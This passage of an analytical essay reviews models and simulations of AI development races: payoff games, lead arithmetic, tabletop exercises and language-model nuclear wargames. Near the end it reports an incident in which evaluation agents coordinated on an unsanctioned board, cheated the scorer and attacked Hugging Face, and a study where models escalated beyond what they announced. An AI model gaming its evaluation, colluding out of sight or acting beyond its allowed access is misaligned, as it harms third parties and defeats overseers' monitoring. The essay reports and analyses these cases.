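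Let *A* be 100 and *B* be 40. Suppose also that a country that accelerates alone always wins, that otherwise each has an even chance, and that acceleration by either adds an expected harm *K* to both. These are the payoffs to the first country:

| | The other keeps to baseline | The other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to baseline | 70 | 40 − *K* |
| It accelerates | 100 − *K* | 70 − *K* |

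If *K* is below 30, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate. If *K* is above 30, each country prefers to do what it expects the other to do, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides exceed the first-mover advantage, but that racing remains possible.

One country's restraint could therefore change the outcome in the second case if the other saw it in time, but in the first case it would only give the other the lead. Tan objects that the game describes a choice made before the race begins. Once the race is on, he argues, each side should assume the other will accelerate, which amounts to setting *q* at 100% in the calculation above. That seems too strong, because neither country can be sure what the other would do after a visible pause, and even a 50%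 chance that it would stop makes a big difference.

"Restraint" in the RAND model also means developing AGI at a normal pace. The model assumes that one country is certain to develop AGI, so it can't show what would happen if both declined to build it.

### Pauses that rivals can see

Real developers adjust their pace as they watch one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster can happen only once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it becomes more likely the further ahead that firm is. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

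A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both keep to the speed of safety, they grow at *g*(α − β) without any risk. When the chance of disaster per year is a constant λ, keeping pace with safety is at least as good for both firms as racing forever if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

For example, if racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the firms give up 10 percentage points of growth by slowing down. Both would gain from slowing down if racing carried a disaster rate above 10% a year.

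Each firm must still resist the temptation to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both racing and pacing are at intermediate risk, and only pacing is at high risk. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety and pauses until either safety or the rival catches up. The pause helps because the follower adds no danger until it draws level. By then safety has advanced, and the follower has the same reason as the leader to stop. But a system already ahead of safety still creates risk during the pause.

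*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simpler game with the same three zones. Two players who are always safe get 59 each. If only one is safe, it gets 5.4, while the unsafe one gets 121.6 if it avoids disaster. Two unsafe players get 68 each if they avoid disaster. Both playing safe becomes stable once the probability of disaster reaches about 52%, and both playing unsafe remains stable up to about 92%. In this game, a disaster wipes out only the winnings of the player who took the risk. If it wiped out both players' winnings, the safe player would also lose its 5.4, and both playing unsafe would be stable at any probability below 100%, much as Tan argues.

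In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its internal capabilities until it deploys them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, more information makes teams more reckless.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent. A firm that stops keeps its existing technology, but the danger continues until its rival stops too. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, both stop within a bounded distance. They stop no later than the point where a firm's profit growth from continuing would no longer exceed the rate of disaster if its rival advanced no further. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it and follow.

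If news of a stop travels slowly, each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first, and if it travels slowly enough, both may race forever. In that case, disaster is certain to happen eventually. At a constant rate of 5% a year, the probability of disaster would be about 63% after twenty years.

The same paper also considers the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever happens. If two rational firms each think the other is likely enough to be such a rival, they race until disaster, even if both are wrong. They do so because neither trusts the other to respond to its restraint. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster, and with high trust they will probably stop.

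### The desperate laggard

Armstrong's model implies that the race becomes more dangerous if the leader's pause lets the second developer catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a closer race isn't always more dangerous. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology and choose when to deploy it. Each can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better.

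If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a pause by the leader could raise the risk by letting the laggard catch up. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it will use the risky technology while it is behind, because that is its only way to win. The risk then falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is too far back to win honestly but close enough to win by taking a shortcut.

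They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states may respond by deploying more dangerous versions. High enmity makes this less likely. If a cautious developer shares its safety methods, some other developers may use them to go faster, not just to reduce their risk.

### Which results survive

The models make quite different assumptions about the prize, the disaster and what players know.

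| Model | The prize | Who suffers from a disaster | What players know about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | One team succeeds, and enmity sets how much the others mind | All teams | Nothing about capabilities, or everything |
| Polborn | One winner, or shares that grow with strength | All players | Not their choices, if all choose at once |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Very large for the first firm | All firms, even those that stayed out | Enough to respond to a credible commitment |
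| Tan | Almost everything for the winner | Both players | Each expects the other to race |
| Abraham and colleagues | More for the first, something for the second | Both countries see the same risks | Not their choices |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuing profits, even during a pause | Both firms | Their progress, at once or after a delay |

A large prize for coming first encourages recklessness in almost all of these models. Enmity does too, and in Stafford's model it never lowers the risk. Measures that make second place more bearable, such as sharing the profits or giving other countries access to the technology, therefore look useful under many different assumptions.

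The prize may also be smaller than it is in most of the models. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research. AI development might also be a race with no end, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead. In that case, a developer that pauses would lose some profit but could start again.

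The effect of the number of developers is much less certain. Adding developers raises the risk in the Chicago model and usually in Armstrong's, but can lower it in Polborn's. These results don't support a confident policy, because one developer's withdrawal could raise or lower the risk depending on which model is closest to the truth and, within Armstrong's model, on who withdraws.

Information has opposite effects in different models because players use it differently. If developers choose their precautions once, knowing that a rival is close only frightens them. If they can see a pause and respond to it, one developer's restraint can encourage another's. Publishing capability scores without any way to check whether laboratories have slowed down would risk frightening developers without encouraging restraint.

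The effect of sharing the harm also varies between models. It removes the incentive to wait in Tan's model, but gives both of Fudenberg and Koh's firms a reason to stop. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models how safe and unsafe strategies spread among competing developers, finds the same results whether or not the harm is shared. The important difference is whether a developer thinks its choice can change its rival's. If a disaster would hit everyone and the rival will go ahead at the same risk regardless, holding back doesn't protect the developer. If the rival would stop too, even a selfish developer may have good reason to stop first.

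## Whether a lead can be turned into control over rivals

In most of the race models, the winner receives a prize. In practice, a first developer can block later ones only if its better AI gives it power over them, and a later developer that wants to take control faces the same problem. Nick Bostrom set out the usual reasoning in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how long AI would take to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and how far apart the leading projects would be during that takeoff. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to overpower the rest. A takeoff of months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

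Bostrom called the winner's position a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as enough superiority for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) adopt this definition in *Against racing to AGI*. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, sets a lower bar by counting China as "near-totally disempowered" if either the Communist Party is ousted or the country stops being a great power. But a former great power could still own data centres, so demoting a rival would not necessarily stop it from building AGI.

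### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months, and the leader is *L* months ahead of the follower on the same curve. The leader's score is then higher by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) cites an estimate that recent software progress has had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. If AI systems took over AI research, the doubling time might shorten to one or two months.

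| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a four-month lead | Lead needed to be 1,000 times ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.6 times | 5 years |
| Four months | 2 times | 3 years 4 months |
| Two months | 4 times | 1 year 8 months |
| One month | 16 times | 10 months |

This is why the same lead can be trivial at one time and alarming at another. A pause also shrinks the lead. If the leader stops for *P* months while the follower carries on, the exponent becomes (*L* − *P*)/*d*, so a four-month pause erases a four-month lead whatever the doubling time. With a one-month doubling time, even a two-month pause cuts the advantage from a four-month lead from 16 times to 4, and a six-month pause gives the follower a fourfold advantage.

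The formula assumes that both developers improve at the same speed. If the leader's AI is good enough to speed up the leader's research, the lead grows. For example, if the leader doubles its score every three months and the follower every four, the ratio between their scores doubles each year. Copying the leader, however, helps the follower.

### Sixteen times better is not sixteen times stronger

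The factor of 16 describes a score on an index, such as the length of task a model can finish or the computing power that older methods would have needed to match it. It does not measure power over other people. A small edge on the index might occasionally give a developer a great deal of power, for instance if it were just enough to find the one flaw that opens a rival's military network. More often, something other than intelligence sets the limit, such as the need to manufacture missiles after designing them.

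Sytsma's formula for economic output gives a rough idea of how much the factor can shrink. Output per person is

*k*^0.3 × *T*^0.7,

where *k* is capital per person and *T* combines the quality of a country's technology with how widely it uses AI. If *T* is 16 times higher in one country and both have the same capital, the first country produces about 7 times as much per person. Investment would eventually raise this to 16 times. But if capital builds up through ordinary saving and wears out at 10% a year, the capital gap takes about ten years to get halfway there on a logarithmic scale. That is a long time to hold a lead that began as four months. The formula is also generous to the leader, because Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace a human worker in any job.

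Military strength may lag even further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought a country was rather unlikely to be able to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would slow the factories that make them.

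### A slow takeoff may still be fast enough

In *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the reassuring half of Bostrom's reasoning. He argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved gradually. A takeoff lasting several years could still be much faster than any technological change so far, so a lead of ordinary length would cover far more technology. If a year of AI-driven progress were worth thirty years of the usual kind, a one-year lead would be like putting an army of 1940 against an army of 1910. The leader could also extend its lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while still using everyone else's.

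The weak point is the assumption that leads will stay about as long as they are now. AI might speed up copying and espionage as much as it speeds up invention. If followers also caught up thirty times faster, the one-year lead would shrink to twelve days, and the armies would still be separated by only a year of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo is right that gradual progress doesn't rule out dominance, but whether it leads to dominance depends on whether AI speeds up invention more than copying and espionage.

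### When a lead feeds itself

Sytsma tries to work out when economic forces widen a lead and when they shrink it. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as an early lead that reinforces itself until, barring a large outside shock, the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time. The term refers to a capacity for dominance based on resources, whether or not the leader wants to dominate anyone or has the military means to do so.

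His model has two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption, the hardware available to run AI and, in some versions, ordinary capital. The leader has a head start, set outside the model, for 3 to 24 months. After it fades, the feedback between the gaps determines what happens.

In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Let *x* be the technology gap and *z* the gap in use, both measured as logarithms of the ratio between the blocs. Once the head start is over,

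- *x* changes at the rate β*z* − *ax*
- *z* changes at the rate ρ*x* − *bz*

Here β is how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how much better AI encourages wider use. The follower closes the technology gap at rate *a* by copying, and the gap in use at rate *b*. If *a* and *b* are positive, the lead grows whenever

βρ > *ab*.

Suppose both gaps would close at 20% a year if left alone, so that *ab* is 0.04. If β and ρ are each 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than *ab*, and the lead fades. If they are each 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than *ab*, and the lead grows. A twofold lead in both technology and use then becomes fourfold after about seven years and sixteenfold after fourteen, even though the follower keeps copying. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

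A shortage of chips and power stations might seem to prevent this, since the leader can't use AI that it has no hardware to run. But the leader can spend some of its extra income on more hardware. Let μ measure how strongly extra income turns into hardware, and let *c* be the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close. With fast investment, the lead now grows if

βμ > *a*(*c* − *μ*).

With *a* and *c* again at 0.2, if the leader's hardware drive is on the scale of 1% of its economy (μ = 0.01), β would have to exceed 3.8, far above Sytsma's highest value of 1. If the drive is on a wartime scale of 10% (μ = 0.1), a β just above 0.2 is enough. The shortage that restrains a leader making a small drive can therefore shut out followers when the leader makes a large one, because the followers are too poor to build their way past it.

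The third route is an intelligence explosion. In the equations, *a* becomes negative, so the technology gap widens even if wider use and hardware contribute nothing.

### What the simulations add

Nobody knows the values of these rates, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 20% of them, the feedback favoured the follower and the lead faded. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years, which requires a difference in growth of roughly 26 percentage points a year. In the rest, the lead reinforced itself, but slowly, and the income gap after twenty years averaged about 30%.

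The "about half" figure mostly reflects the ranges chosen for the simulations, rather than how likely dominance is. The technology gap's effect on itself could be anything from −0.30 to 0.50 with equal probability, and that range alone produced an intelligence explosion in roughly five-eighths of the runs. Nearly 80% of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only about 5% of the others. The upper limit of 0.50 depends on a guess that a quarter of the speed-up in software would stay out of the follower's reach. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, the simulations are evidence that extreme economic dominance is unlikely too, though not impossible.

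The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. The lead faded in about 20% of runs whether the head start lasted 3 months or 24. With fast investment, though, a longer head start raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. This suggests that a pause that only shortens the lead would not change the kind of race the developers are in. If the follower overtook the leader during the pause, the same feedback would start to favor the follower.

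Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to develop, which leaves time to react. Sytsma tested responses that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. A strong campaign to slow the leader's research and its accumulation of hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but only 12% of those with one. Acting earlier was more effective. Efforts to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets were much less effective in both cases.

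The model leaves out wars, alliances and AI systems that escape control, and it keeps every rate constant. Sytsma notes that the lead could stop growing at some very large size if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, for instance because they had more to copy. That seems likely enough that the hundredfold figure shouldn't be taken literally.

### How followers could stay close

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer of AGI would get far enough ahead to overpower its rivals. They imagine AI moving through numbered levels of capability. It might take an AI at level 30 to overpower a rival at level 15, and the first developer to reach AGI may be only one or two levels ahead. People who want their country to race seem to assume that, at some level, a one-level lead is enough.

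Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a large gap would be hard to open. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Followers can also train their models on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal that model. They report that people generally put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means defeating the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. A theft would immediately reduce the lead, *L*, to zero, whatever the doubling time, if the thieves had the chips and skill to use the model. To stay level with the leader, the thieves would then have to match its progress or steal again.

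A country that believed it was about to lose everything might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. An obvious lead is therefore partly self-defeating, because the closer it seems to being decisive, the more reason rivals have to attack the leader.

These arguments are weaker if takeoff is very fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that better AI could find more efficient algorithms, which could produce still better AI, but they leave open whether these gains might escape the diminishing returns. A thief who needs three months to break in and steal a model also gains much less if it is obsolete by the time he has it running.

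### Richer rivals and hidden missiles

In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even if the leader became a hundred times richer, it could not conquer a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not given Washington any noticeable power to make it stop building them. This suggests that a first developer might also struggle to stop nuclear-armed rivals from building AGI. A data centre is easier to find than a buried warhead, but bombing one in a nuclear-armed country risks the same retaliation.

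Fearon thinks the leader could escape this only with a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles more or less at once, in thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If the rival had 200 separately hidden weapons and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all would be about 13%.

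The rival could make the job harder still. Fearon suggests decoys, or weapons hidden in the oceans, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. A state worried that AI could find submarines at sea could move its missile submarines to a large inland lake. It could counter a missile shield by using missiles that change course at random or by smuggling bombs in by sea. A cyberattack would probably disable the rival's command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or bring down the government before the system recovered.

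A superintelligence might find a way to win that nobody has anticipated. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows that it might produce a "wonder weapon" able to get past cyber defences and outwit any enemy system, and quotes a comparison with the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. Rendall and colleagues are unconvinced by Fearon's confidence. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and point out that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable.

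Our failure to think of a weapon that would give the first developer control over its rivals is weak evidence that none is possible. But it also makes it hard to claim that the developer could count on having one, or to say how large a lead it would need. A cautious developer that relied on such a weapon would be risking the destruction of cities on a plan it could not test.

Fearon's case is strongest if change is gradual, since countermeasures take time to build. He accepts that time lags could matter, especially in conventional war, where an early user of AGI might seize territory from a weaker neighbour or disable an enemy's communications before the other side could adapt. But the attacker also needs time to build hardware. A takeoff of days or weeks, as Bostrom describes, would leave neither side much time, and only attacks that need no new hardware, such as hacking and persuasion,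 would benefit fully from the lead.

### Getting people to use it

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from people and institutions adopting those products. Only invention can move as fast as laboratory research. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings and working practices around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

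If they are right, a developer six months ahead in the laboratory may be barely ahead in the economy or on the battlefield. Rivals would have years to copy the technology before it transformed anything. Sytsma's hundredfold gaps would also be less likely, since a small ρ means better AI does little to encourage wider use.

Their argument applies less well to a project that uses its AGI internally. A laboratory can use its own system to do AI research without waiting for hospitals and ministries to adopt it, so slow adoption elsewhere doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in software. But to gain military control from the result, somebody would still have to persuade generals to rely on it or build forces that didn't need generals. An AI could also do some kinds of harm, such as breaking into badly protected computers, even if its victims hadn't adopted AI.

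### Less power to block, and enough to destroy

These doubts apply to both developers. If a lead of a few months rarely becomes control over rivals, the first developer probably can't use its AGI to stop the others, and it gives up less by surrendering its lead than Bostrom's reasoning suggests. A later developer that hoped to rule the world would meet the same obstacles, and might also face a first developer with its own AGI. This makes conquest by either developer less of a worry, unless takeoff is very fast.

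A model that cannot give its developer control over rivals could still be very destructive. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that a model need only be "good enough" to design a new pathogen or carry out a crippling cyberattack. He expects such models to become widely accessible before effective worldwide safeguards exist. Fearon, though sceptical about dominance, shares the worry. If AGI let individuals everywhere make and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, he thinks it obvious that more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He is slightly less worried about states, because they have to fear retaliation and keep their own populations from getting sick.

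A destructive act requires a fixed level of ability, so the ratio between the leader's ability and the follower's hardly matters. Suppose the first developer's system becomes able to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen in January, and a careless developer's system reaches the same level a year later. If measured capability doubles every month, the first developer will then be about 4,000 times ahead, but the careless developer's customers will still be able to make the pathogen. The lead helps only if people spend that year on vaccines, better detection and controls on the supplies an attacker would need.

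## Simulated races, simulated crises and groups of AI agents

Researchers can simulate an AI race, with people or, more recently, language models playing the parts, to study what a second developer might do if the first held back. A real race can't be rerun to test this. Players in these exercises can bluff, panic and change their minds, unlike the firms in most models of AI races. But someone has to write the rules, and it is often hard to tell whether a result comes from the players or the rules.

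### People playing governments and laboratories

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more rigid tabletop game the following year. Players run states such as the United States and China, or companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, that are all trying to develop radically transformative AI. Looking back on 43 games over four years, the facilitators concluded that races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. They also saw that the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile.

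Forty-three games is a lot for this kind of exercise, but the lessons are based on the facilitators' experience of running them. Every player also starts out wanting the technology, so the results are better evidence of what happens once a race is under way than of whether a developer would decline to enter one.

A tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bears more directly on the question of who holds back. One participant played two versions. In the first, the American executive branch was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participant expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, the pause held, and the humans won easily. In the second, the worried and competent government was China's, which would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance. The laboratories, the safety community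 and Europe behaved roughly as people expect them to. The AIs won easily, and the participant remarked that China has much less leverage than the United States.

Two games are weak evidence, especially since chance partly determined the AIs' goals in the second. Still, the cautious government was competent both times, and the outcome seems to have depended on whether it could get the others to stop.

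*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which players advise the American President. The players first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support.

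Players often wanted more investment and looser energy rules, and some saw a case for giving laboratories access to classified data. Players who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

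This agrees with the race models, in which a bigger prize for coming first makes players more reckless. In the exercise, however, the players had to guess how big the prize was. They had to judge China's timetable and the company's claim for themselves, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the first country's advantage would last. If a lead of a few months rarely turns into control over rivals, officials who knew that might be more willing to slow down.

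All the players in Two Moonshots are on the American side, so China's actions are scripted. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency with a similar cast, a simulated committee of the US National Security Council. Exercises like these can show what makes American advisers want to race, but not how Beijing would respond to an offer to slow down.

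### A second developer in the script

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that deliberately included a careless follower. They were held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a Cabinet. In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government can act against FlowGPT's developer, but doing so would be embarrassing and expensive because it has publicly backed and funded the company. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government loses its leverage. The attacks could now continue even if FlowGPT's developer behaved perfectly.

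The officials wanted several things they did not have:

- agreed thresholds for treating an AI incident as a national crisis;
- a review of how exposed vital systems were to attack;
- experts who could evaluate a model without relying on its developer;
- international arrangements that could start working quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow.

Because the designers decided that the follower would catch up, the exercises are not evidence that a real follower would do so that fast. The officials' requests are more informative, because nearly all of them are for things that somebody has to set up before the second model arrives. Any time gained from the first developer's restraint could be used to do that.

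A larger RAND exercise pointed in a similar direction. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran it ten times with 119 officials, analysts and other experts, who faced a simulated pandemic after the accidental release of a virus generated with AI. According to a summary, ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible. Players consistently prioritized medical countermeasures, better detection and partnerships with private companies. But people already in a pandemic have obvious reasons to ask for medicine, so their choices are weaker evidence of what they would have done a year earlier, when they might still have kept the capability from spreading.

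All these players also know that they are in an exercise, so they won't have to face victims if they order an attack or voters if they make a concession. It isn't clear whether this makes them more or less warlike than they would be in reality.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Language models can play more games than ministers have time for and can write out their reasoning at every move. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

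In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The scenarios ranged from a test of an alliance to a struggle for a regime's survival. Twelve games had a deadline.

On every turn, each player assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. The players don't see each other's choices until both have chosen. They have 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each option has a score that the players can't see, such as 125 for nuclear alerts and posturing, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening a strategic nuclear attack, and 1,000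 for all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaces a move with a more violent one, and only the player that made the move knows it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached a strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 36% | 29% |
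| Deliberately chose all-out war | Never | Never | Once |

The win counts exclude games that a model played against itself, but the percentages include them. Each model's percentage covers only 14 appearances, so one appearance changes it by about seven percentage points.

GPT-5.2's games without a deadline come closest here to testing one-sided restraint. The model announced restraint and practised it, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It lost all four games, although it had the larger share of nuclear power.

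The alliance scenario allows a closer comparison, because several pairs played it. Claude against Gemini climbed to 850. GPT-5.2 against Claude peaked at 575, still above the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond 125 in 40 turns, though one of them lost territory throughout. GPT-5.2's restraint kept escalation low only when its opponent was also restrained. Each pair played only one game, so this is more an illustration than a finding, but it fits the race models in which a pause works if the rival pauses too.

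### The deadline

GPT-5.2 was much less restrained when it had a deadline. It won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six wins came in games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, this would happen only about 3% of the time. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change.

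In one game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint. Its opponent, Gemini, then cited GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened and predicted a conventional attack. With defeat approaching, GPT-5.2 instead chose an extensive campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. GPT-5.2's behavior resembles that of the desperate laggard in Stafford and colleagues' race model.

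A real developer could face a deadline of this kind if it learned that a rival would have AGI within a month. A pause by the leader would postpone the deadline only if the follower believed the pause was real, and public statements might not persuade the follower. In the simulated crises, Claude's moves matched its announcements 84% of the time at the lowest levels of escalation. At the middle levels, which include the first use of nuclear weapons, it escalated further than it had announced 70% of the time. An opponent that trusted Claude because of its early record would often have been misled when the stakes were higher.

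### Why the models never backed down

The models seldom deterred one another. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when losing badly. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

This seems to weaken the hope that several AGIs would hold each other in check, although the game gave the models reasons to be stubborn. A player won by coming out ahead of its opponent and got no credit for ending a crisis peacefully. In one scenario, the challenger's instructions said that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited them when it explained its aggression. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so Gemini was at least partly acting the role when, playing that leader, it wrote that unpredictability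 was a useful tool.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from training in which people rated its answers, though he can't check this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the training made violence less likely without ruling it out. A developer that tested such a model only in calm, open-ended situations could badly misjudge it.

This is weak evidence of what an AGI would do. The three models are far less capable than an AGI, and they were playing nuclear-armed countries, which differ from AI projects in important ways. For example, a country can see most of its rival's army, but a laboratory may not know how good its rival's best model is. The experiment is more useful as a warning against assuming that AI systems will be peaceful by default.

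### Cooperation with conditions

In 2025 Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments in which language models played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which was disastrous against hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. The models' written reasoning took account of the opponent's strategy and how long the game might last.

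Textbook payoffs show why unconditional cooperation does so badly. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player that defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over ten rounds, a player that always cooperates scores 0 against one that always defects, which scores 50. A player that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move loses to the constant defector by only 14 to 9, and it still earns 30 against another cooperator.

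A developer that pauses but resumes work if its rivals carry on is roughly following the copying strategy. It loses little by pausing first, as long as it can see what its rivals do and many rounds remain. In a one-round game, the copier scores 0 against a defector, just like the player that always cooperates. If a rival's next system could be decisive, the developer that paused may not get a second round in which to respond.

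### Seven hundred agents from one laboratory

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents organised the attack on Hugging Face, although nobody had planned for them to cooperate. OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident over six days at OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

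METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. They do not seem to have been after power or money. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter account of the same inquiry, adds that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours and then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it. At least one agent refused to join in because it judged the activity malicious, but the attack went ahead.

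Unlike the crisis games, this incident had a real victim and no script calling for an attack. It shows that a large group of agents can organise itself around a goal that its developer never gave it. It is weak evidence about how the AGIs of rival projects would treat one another, because all these agents came from OpenAI and faced the same evaluation. They had a common interest from the start, which the AGIs of two hostile governments would probably lack.

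The incident matters to anyone who relies on many AI systems to prevent each other from misbehaving. If the agents in a future AGI project shared a dangerous goal, adding more agents of the same kind to watch them might only give them more helpers.

OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were spoofed, which is a reason for caution about any explanation of AI behaviour that relies on what the agents wrote, including the reasons that Payne's models gave for nuclear escalation.

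## How quickly followers catch up

The size of the leader's lead in the race models and exercises was an assumption. Published test scores give some idea of how far ahead real developers have been, and so of how long a cautious developer could wait before another matched its system.

### Time at the top

The research institute Epoch AI gives each model a single score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

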